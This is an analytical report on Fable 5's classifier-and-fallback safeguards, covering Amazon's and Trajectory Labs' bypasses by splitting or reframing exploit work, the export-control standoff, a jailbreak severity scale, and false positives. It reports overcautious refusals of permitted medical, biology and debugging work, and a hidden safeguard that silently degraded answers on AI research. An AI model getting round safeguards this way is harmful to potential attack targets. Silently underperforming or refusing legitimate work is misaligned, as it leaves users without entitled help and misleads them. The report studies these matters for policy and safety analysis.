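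The most informative attempt came from Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a complete exploit from it alone. But in ten sessions, the testers split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as one to repair a flaw and another to test the repair. They never showed Fable the real target or the overall aim. In four of those sessions, they got a working exploit by combining Fable's output with help from a weaker model.

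In three of the four cases, the weaker model assembled the exploit from Fable's harmless-looking material. In the fourth, Fable wrote several components and ran the script that combined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target. Anthropic argues that the weaker model supplied the critical steps in all four cases, and expects that such models could do about as well on their own.

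If that is right, Fable added little uplift. But Anthropic states it as an expectation and reports no test of the weaker model on its own. The testers could easily run one, since they already have the four tasks and could give the weaker model the same time and help without Fable's contribution. The result would also matter for routing more generally, because the formula for expected harm assumes each answer comes from either the strong model or the weak one, whereas an attacker can use the strong model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts and the weak one for the rest.

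## The Fable 5 bypass report: what counts as a failure of the router

Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's classifiers, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model three days after launch. Anthropic argued in June that weaker models could have produced the same answers. If that is true, the router wrongly let a request through, but an attacker would have gained almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

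### From launch to shutdown and back

The first public claim of a jailbreak came within days of the launch on 9 June. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous figure known for jailbreaking AI models, posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that the method only got the model to continue after it had refused in conversation, and didn't disable the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general information from public sources.

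The report doesn't say which model wrote those other answers. If Opus 4.8 wrote them, the router worked as designed, and any harmful content was a failure of the fallback model's own safeguards.

The Amazon report had far greater consequences. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the next two days, relying mostly on unnamed sources. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, contacted administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

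On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a national security threat without giving details. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

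Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that on 26 June the government let some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra classifier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

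### What the bypass gave away

The fullest outside description of Amazon's findings comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. Anthropic shared the report with her privately, and she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request for a security review. The researchers then presented the work as ordinary maintenance and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

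People familiar with Amazon's concerns described them differently. They told Axios that the main problem was proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate how to exploit a flaw (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Security teams often use these to understand and fix a flaw, but an attacker could use one as a starting point.

Anthropic agreed that Fable had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

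In the terms of the harm formula, a missed request does more harm than one the router catches and sends to the fallback model by

*S* − (1 − *r*)*W*

If the fallback model gives the same answer and never refuses, *S* equals *W*, *r* is zero, and the miss adds no harm. If Opus refuses nothing, the success rates from Anthropic's launch tests imply that missing a request to write a Firefox exploit adds about 14 times as much harm as missing one to reproduce a known flaw. A router built to withhold extra capability can therefore tolerate far more missed requests to reproduce known flaws.

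This supports Anthropic's view of the answers Amazon got, but it is weaker support for the company's broader claim that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. Some of the flaws were already public and the researchers had planted others, so they may have been easy to find. The same technique might also work on harder code. Anthropic could test this by trying the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, but its announcement doesn't describe such a test.

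Anthropic also doesn't say in the announcement how often each model succeeded. A model that finds a flaw on the first attempt is much more useful to an attacker than one that finds it once in fifty attempts and raises false alarms on the others. Anthropic was also judging its own product while the government was keeping it off the market. Moussouris supports Anthropic's description of the work as defensive, but she doesn't mention in her article testing other models herself. She says Amazon's researchers also tried Opus, so their results could provide a more independent comparison.

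Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The announcement gives no results from those tests. If CAISI did think this of the original safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with an order from its own department's secretary. But safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap, so CAISI's reported view doesn't settle how far Amazon's technique could have gone.

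### Why the government acted

The government's reasons are known mainly from anonymous comments to Axios. Sources said Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat. An administration official said other models did not pose such a threat because they were below Mythos's level. The official said models at or above that level would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could make sure its defences were ready. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated and was "overly confident". The source thought that fixing the problem or pausing access would have prevented the order.

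The best version of this case starts with Fable's design, which is essentially Mythos behind a set of classifiers. If researchers got past those classifiers within two days by presenting a request differently, an official could reasonably wonder whether a determined attacker with much more time could get more dangerous requests through.

Anthropic responds that a small bypass should let through only requests in the safety margin, while the dangerous requests stay blocked. On that view, a small bypass is weak evidence that dangerous requests can get through, though the jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute developed before launch had already gone further.

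Export controls were still a poor fit for the problem. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using the bypass, while its foreign employees would have lost access. The order also covered Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted partners for defensive work.

Moussouris argued that the behaviour Amazon reported couldn't meaningfully be fixed, because a model that repairs code and tests the repair has to understand the flaw. She had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. In 2013, its members added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they accidentally covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls on Fable, according to CyberScoop. Senator Mark Warner pointed to the administration's open hostility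 to Anthropic and questioned whether national security was the real motive.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic could call the bypass minor while officials treated it as an emergency. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a four-axis scale it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

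| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models | Other tools can already do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts |
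| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or its discoverer keeps it secret |

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick fix or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another. If capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops at CJS-0.

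*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic's most detailed example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Suppose a jailbreak had made a model find the flaw in December 2021, the month it became public, when no other tool could. The capability gain would be large, but if the technique found only this flaw, its breadth would score zero, which would hold down the total. Assessors could still raise the level, because the draft specifically mentions new, hard-to-find critical flaws in widely used software as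 a reason for raising it.

If the same jailbreak made a model find Log4Shell today, the jailbreak would add no capability, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. It would be rated CJS-0 even if it were public and took no effort to use. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the available tools have changed.

By this rule, Amazon's bypass also rates CJS-0, regardless of the other three axes, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right and covers everything the technique can do. The rating therefore depends heavily on which models are used for comparison. A company can influence this, since every capable model it releases reduces the capability gain from later jailbreaks.

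Defenders have also had years to patch Log4Shell, whereas a flaw that Opus 4.8 could find may still be unpatched because nobody has looked for it. An attacker who learned of such a flaw from Fable could do serious damage. The score would still be zero, because the attacker could have learned of the flaw elsewhere.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The US government recently stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. The scores measure how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected system is exposed.

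The CJS draft has a similar gap, because none of its four axes measures what the model has access to. A jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems is much more dangerous than the same jailbreak of a customer service chatbot. Resilient Cyber also argues that people will doubt a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer an outside body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project, but the concern about companies rating their own models applies whichever body might replace them.

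### What the repair bought

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also makes Fable flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how much more often.

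The blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus refuses, the repair therefore barely reduces harm. Meanwhile, in the invented service described at the start, raising the false-positive rate from 2% to 3% would send another 9,990 harmless requests to the fallback model, and honest users would have about 1,000 fewer tasks solved.

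The repair makes more sense as a precaution in case the technique also works on harder flaws. It probably also helped get the controls lifted, since Anthropic developed it in close cooperation with the government. But the 99% figure applies to one known technique, and an attacker who adapts may succeed much more often.

Moussouris was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique, but she was right that blocking it would hurt defenders. In July, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hold defenders back while flaws accumulate. Anthropic later moved partway towards her position with Fable 5.1, which allows source-code searches that make up much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to do.

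### How long withholding helps

A router can keep a dangerous skill from the public only until someone releases an open-weight model that has it. People who download such a model can remove its safeguards and run it where no company can monitor them.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The leading open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, but less capable than Opus 4.8.

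Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The table combines the scores in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* with Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8.

| Test | Mythos 5 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
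|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 83.8% | 84.5% | 78.1% |
| ExploitBench (progress towards a full exploit) | 78.0% | 54.4% | 40% |

In about two months, Z.ai's models went from trailing Fable's fallback model to beating it on both tests. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 does as well as Mythos 5, so Fable's classifiers no longer withhold any advantage. On ExploitBench they still do, but the gap between Mythos 5 and the best alternative in the table has shrunk from 38 points, when that was Opus 4.8, to about 24 now that it is GLM-5.3.

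In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI, put the overall gap at six to seven months. If that gap holds for Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026, an open-weight model should match it in December 2026 or January 2027. AISI warned that its own estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

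GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by so much that Uren (2026) was premature in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that it was already too late to keep these abilities from malicious users. Six months can be valuable if defenders use the strong model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. They have many flaws to repair, since Z.ai listed 2,436 vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found in 269 open-source projects. The export controls used up some of this time, because even the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 had gone two weeks without it.

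Repairs also have to reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws they fix. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October studied security fixes for Firefox that its developers had published but not yet shipped in an update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with this model can work from the published fix instead of having to discover a flaw.

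## What Fable 5's switching costs legitimate users

Legitimate users are worse off whenever Fable's classifiers needlessly move them to a weaker model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers reported rates from 2% to about 35%. These figures can all be right because they measure different things.

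### Why the published rates differ

Most customers' sessions have nothing to do with viruses or software exploits, but tests of AI models contain a lot of science. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, recorded switches to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. Most of the switched tasks were science questions. The rate was only 2% on GDPval-AA, the benchmark in the index that covers everyday professional work.

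Long tasks also give the classifiers more chances to fire. Fable's safeguards intervened in about 35% of the tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of more than 1,000 professional tasks for AI agents, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. If each step had a hypothetical 1% chance of causing a switch, a five-step session would be interrupted 4.9% of the time and a 43-step task 35% of the time.

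| Measurement | What it counts | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, professional work | Tasks | 2% |
| Anthropic, early use of Fable 5 | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, whole index | Tasks | About 8% |
| Anthropic, command-line programming | Trials | 20.9% |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | Long tasks | About 35% |
| Artificial Analysis, whole index, Fable 5.1 | Output tokens | About 4% |

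The last row shows how much of the text the fallback models wrote. A switch near the end of a long task adds little to that figure, though it would count fully in the other rows.

Hardly anyone who runs a benchmark means harm, so the switching rates on benchmarks are close to false-positive rates for that kind of work. However, those rates include some dual-use requests that Anthropic intends to block for all unverified users. The session rate also includes real attackers, but probably too few to change it much.

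### How much the scores fall

When Fable refuses a question, an evaluator can either let Opus answer it, which measures what a user with fallback gets, or count the refusal as a failure. The second can happen by accident. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide to the institute's testing software, warns that a refusal typically scores zero and then looks the same as a genuine failure.

Scores can depend a lot on whether another model answers the questions Fable 5 refuses. Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because Fable 5 refused many biology and cybersecurity questions (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The table compares Vals AI's scores with and without the fallback. The June scores, without fallback, come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, and the September scores come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

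| Test | Fallback answers accepted | Fallback answers counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions), Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line programming), Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

Under the stricter rule, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. Its score dropped by 37.6 points because it no longer got credit for questions that Fable refused and Opus answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. The overall index barely changed, presumably because few of its tasks involve the restricted subjects.

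But a user with fallback lost almost nothing on GPQA Diamond. The score with fallback was 93.18%, and Anthropic measured 94.1% for Mythos 5, the same model without these restrictions. The difference is within Vals AI's margin of error. Opus 4.8 could answer the blocked questions nearly as well. Anthropic considers this test saturated, meaning it is now too easy to show differences between the best models.

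For a user with fallback, the loss on any test is

loss = share of tasks switched × (strong model's score on those tasks − score after the switch)

On harder work, the second factor can be large. In Anthropic's own run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Fable switched to Opus in only 20.9% of trials, but it lost 3.7 points relative to Mythos, most of the 5.3-point gap between Mythos and Opus. If the switches caused the whole loss, switched trials scored about 18 points lower on average than they would have with Mythos. The classifiers may have interrupted the tasks where Fable was furthest ahead of Opus, or Opus may have performed poorly when it took over half-finished work. Some of the gap could also be chance, since Anthropic ran only 445 trials each for Mythos and Opus.

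The results from *Agents' Last Exam* are harder to interpret. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports pass rates of 22.8% for tasks that Fable completed itself, 17.6% for tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus, and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 working alone. The 5.2-point gap between the first two wasn't necessarily caused by switching, because the diverted tasks may have been harder for any model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of what seem to be Fable's undiverted tasks, and 24.0% of the diverted and undiverted tasks together. The diverted tasks were therefore probably no harder for GPT-5.5, which makes it more likely that switching caused much of Fable's drop. However, if the safeguards had diverted 35% of tasks, Fable's combined pass rate would be 21.0%, but the article gives 22.0%. The evaluators may have counted or weighted the tasks in a way that the article doesn't explain.

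### Programmers who look like attackers

Complaints about false positives began at launch. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised Fable but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

The extra classifier that Anthropic added in July made Fable worse for some programmers. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares Fable's scores on Mercor's benchmarks before and after the change. Fable's software engineering score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, which roughly halved its lead over Opus 4.8.

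Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that required finding faults from software logs, where Fable's score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. Its score fell by only two points on tasks that required connecting pieces of software, and hardly changed on a separate benchmark of professional services. The new classifier is the most likely cause, though Mercor doesn't report how many tasks were switched. Anthropic lists debugging and log analysis among the harmless uses it means to allow, so the classifier seems to have flagged permitted work.

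Security-related code doesn't always trigger a switch. In June, before the extra classifier was added, the security company Endor Labs gave Fable 200 security-related coding tasks and recorded no content-policy blocks. But Endor Labs ran at least some of the tasks in Claude Code, which switches to Opus automatically and records the switch in a separate log entry, so a count of blocks could have missed tasks that Opus finished.

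Fable 5.1 relaxed the cybersecurity rules in September, but some specialised work still suffered. In SRE Bench, 195 of the 262 tasks needed a fallback model. SRE normally stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Vals AI's percentages imply that Fable passed 42% of the tasks it handled alone (28 of 67), while the pass rate on switched tasks was 16% (32 of 195). The switched tasks may have been harder, but an engineer in this field would still spend most of their time with a weaker model.

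### Doctors and biologists

At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on eight sets of medical questions before Anthropic narrowed the rules. The tests used the API without fallback, so a flagged question got no answer. The table shows the four text benchmarks.

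| Benchmark | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5, all questions | Fable 5, answered questions only | Opus 4.8, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA (medical research papers) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 52.7% |
| RareBench (rare diseases, first diagnosis correct) | 99.4% | 0.4% | Too few answers | 27.4% |

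Opus 4.8 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of these sets. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable matches or beats the other models whenever it answers, but they compare Fable's results on the questions it answered with the other models' results on every question. If the questions Fable refused were harder than average, this comparison overstates Fable's relative performance.

On MedQA, though, most of the questions that Fable refused or got wrong were not hard, since all three other models in the study answered 215 of the 258 correctly. With fallback turned on, Fable would probably have scored about 96%, slightly above Opus alone. The 15-point drop is therefore mostly due to using the API without fallback. The researchers thought the missing fallback contradicted Anthropic's description of the system, but fallback is optional in the API.

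Fable's refusals don't match the danger of the questions very well. On MedQA, 92.3% of the questions it refused came from the basic-science part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of those it answered. On RareBench, which asks for likely diagnoses from a list of symptoms, Fable refused almost every case of inherited metabolic disease, including phenylketonuria, which doctors usually look for in newborns. It answered more cases of autoimmune disease in adults.

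Rewording the prompt helped only a little. After Okonkwo and colleagues removed the instruction to act as a clinical support system, Fable still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases it had refused before. Its first diagnosis was correct in 39.4% of the 104 newly answered cases, compared with 27.4% for Opus on the full set, but the 104 may have been unusually easy. In one group of cases, three patients had Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and Fable answered two of their cases and refused the third.

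Doctors who used Claude's apps lost less, because they got an answer from Opus instead of a refusal. On HealthBench, a test of general health questions, Anthropic reported scores of 62.7 for Mythos 5 and 59.3 for Opus 4.8. On a version for health professionals, the scores were 66.0 and 56.9, so professionals lost more from a switch.

Users also lost time when the safeguards interrupted their work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and ended some sessions in the middle of a task.

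Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay Fable for everyone by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. A biologist who was switched to Opus 4.8 would have been using Opus during that delay anyway, so they lost little. The broad block is easier to defend as a temporary measure than a permanent one, because the benefit of an early release fades while the false positives continue.

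### The August biology update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in tests across its products. To do this, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and tested it again.

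The update was meant to let through everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and more clinical work by health professionals. Fable still switched to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, for dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The update also narrowed the safety margin but did not remove it.

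Anthropic's announcement gave no rate of missed harmful requests, before or after the change. It said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Readers can't infer the miss rate from the 85% figure, because harmful requests are too rare to affect that figure much. Suppose 100,000 biology requests include 100 harmful ones, and the update cuts flags from 90,000 to 13,500. If the new classifier caught only 50 of the harmful requests instead of 99, the total number of flags would change by less than 0.4%.

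Anthropic says both that the classifier now better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and that its boundary lets more requests through. To tell how much protection the company gave up, if any, outsiders would need detection rates on the same harmful requests, including jailbreaks, before and after the change.

Fable still often refused requests from professional biologists after the update. The day Fable 5.1 was released in September, LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, reported results from 10,552 runs of the new model on biology tasks. Fable refused every long task and nearly all those on drug development and biosecurity. On one drug development benchmark, it answered 7 of 100 tasks.

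This is consistent with Anthropic's 85%, which describes its own mix of traffic. Switches can fall sharply on questions about symptoms and hardly change for a drug researcher. Some refusals went beyond obviously dangerous subjects. Fable often refused to interpret human genetic variants linked to disease or drug response, but it never refused tasks about laboratory animals such as mice and zebrafish.

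Fable's refusal rate also depended on the software it worked through. On one benchmark, the rate was 49.3% with a program called Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the analysis had begun. By then, Fable had typically written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands, and in 40% of these cases it had opened a file in a format biologists use for data on individual cells. The raw data may therefore have triggered the classifier, and a researcher can't easily reword data. LatchBio recommends turning on fallback to avoid losing the work already done.

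### The safeguard that users could not see

In all these cases, a user or evaluator could find out that a safeguard had acted. But when Fable detected some work on advanced language models, it would originally answer less effectively, without indicating this to the user or switching to another model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the passage of the original system card that disclosed this.

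Anthropic said it could alter the prompt, push the model's activations in a chosen direction (as NeuroArmor does), or add a small set of trained parameters (as MoGU does). According to Anthropic's revised system card, early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, so the company tracked the model's apparent distress. The card reports that the launched version did not increase this distress, but it doesn't measure how much worse the answers became.

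The original card estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Goldman also reported the 0.03% figure. Anthropic removed both numbers when it rewrote this passage in the 11 June revision, so they apply only to the hidden version of the safeguard.

Although only 0.03% of traffic was affected, the effect on the organisations concerned could have been large. If all of that traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests. The true share was probably lower, since companies that build language models tend to be heavy users.

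The case for hiding the safeguard is that attackers can learn from visible notices by changing a request a little at a time until the notice stops appearing. If the classifier's boundary lies close to the dangerous requests, the first version that gets through may still be almost as useful to them as the original. A wide safety margin forces them to change the request more, but it also catches more honest users. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic said that hidden safeguards could be aimed more narrowly and had let it launch quickly with very few false positives.

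A competitor could still probe for a hidden safeguard by sending Fable similar tasks on restricted and unrestricted subjects and comparing the quality of the answers. This takes more time and many more attempts than reading a notice, so secrecy slows an attacker down. But an honest user has no reason to run such a test, and a researcher who got a deliberately weakened answer might abandon a good idea or spend days looking for a mistake in their own code.

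Secrecy also makes a safeguard's effects harder to measure. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software records when a fallback model takes over, and evaluators can report those results separately. With the hidden safeguard, the software would have recorded Fable as the model that answered, and evaluators couldn't have used that record to tell a weakened answer from an ordinary failure. Outsiders would also find it hard to check even a very low count of false positives if the affected users don't know they were affected.

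Criticism began within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who develops open AI models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned". He accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, even if frustrating, and asked why it hadn't built a visible filter for AI research.

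Others objected to the restriction itself, so notifying users does not address their objection. Goldman reports that Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, told followers that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. He thought this would increase the imbalance of power without stopping the frontier from advancing.

Within days, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Lambert welcomed the change but said it didn't fully restore trust, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

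On balance, the visible version is better even if it interrupts more people. A user who knows about a false positive can reword the request, use another company's model or complain, and complaints help Anthropic correct the classifier. There is some evidence that the visible classifier still allows AI research. In September, Fable 5.1 ranked first on Vals AI's benchmark of autonomous language-model research and development, with 35.0% against 32.1% for Opus 5, though Vals AI doesn't say how many of the tasks involved a fallback model.

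Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests to make coordinated probing more expensive, but this is a weak deterrent for short prompts. At Fable's price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 blocked attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. If each attempt included 100,000 tokens of files or earlier conversation, 10,000 attempts would cost $10,000. That might stop an amateur but not a large company or a government.

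Legitimate users pay the same charge when a classifier blocks their query by mistake, and they may not expect it. When a fallback model answers, the response doesn't include the category of classifier that blocked the first attempt. UK AISI therefore warns that its software's cost estimates can be lower than the actual bill.
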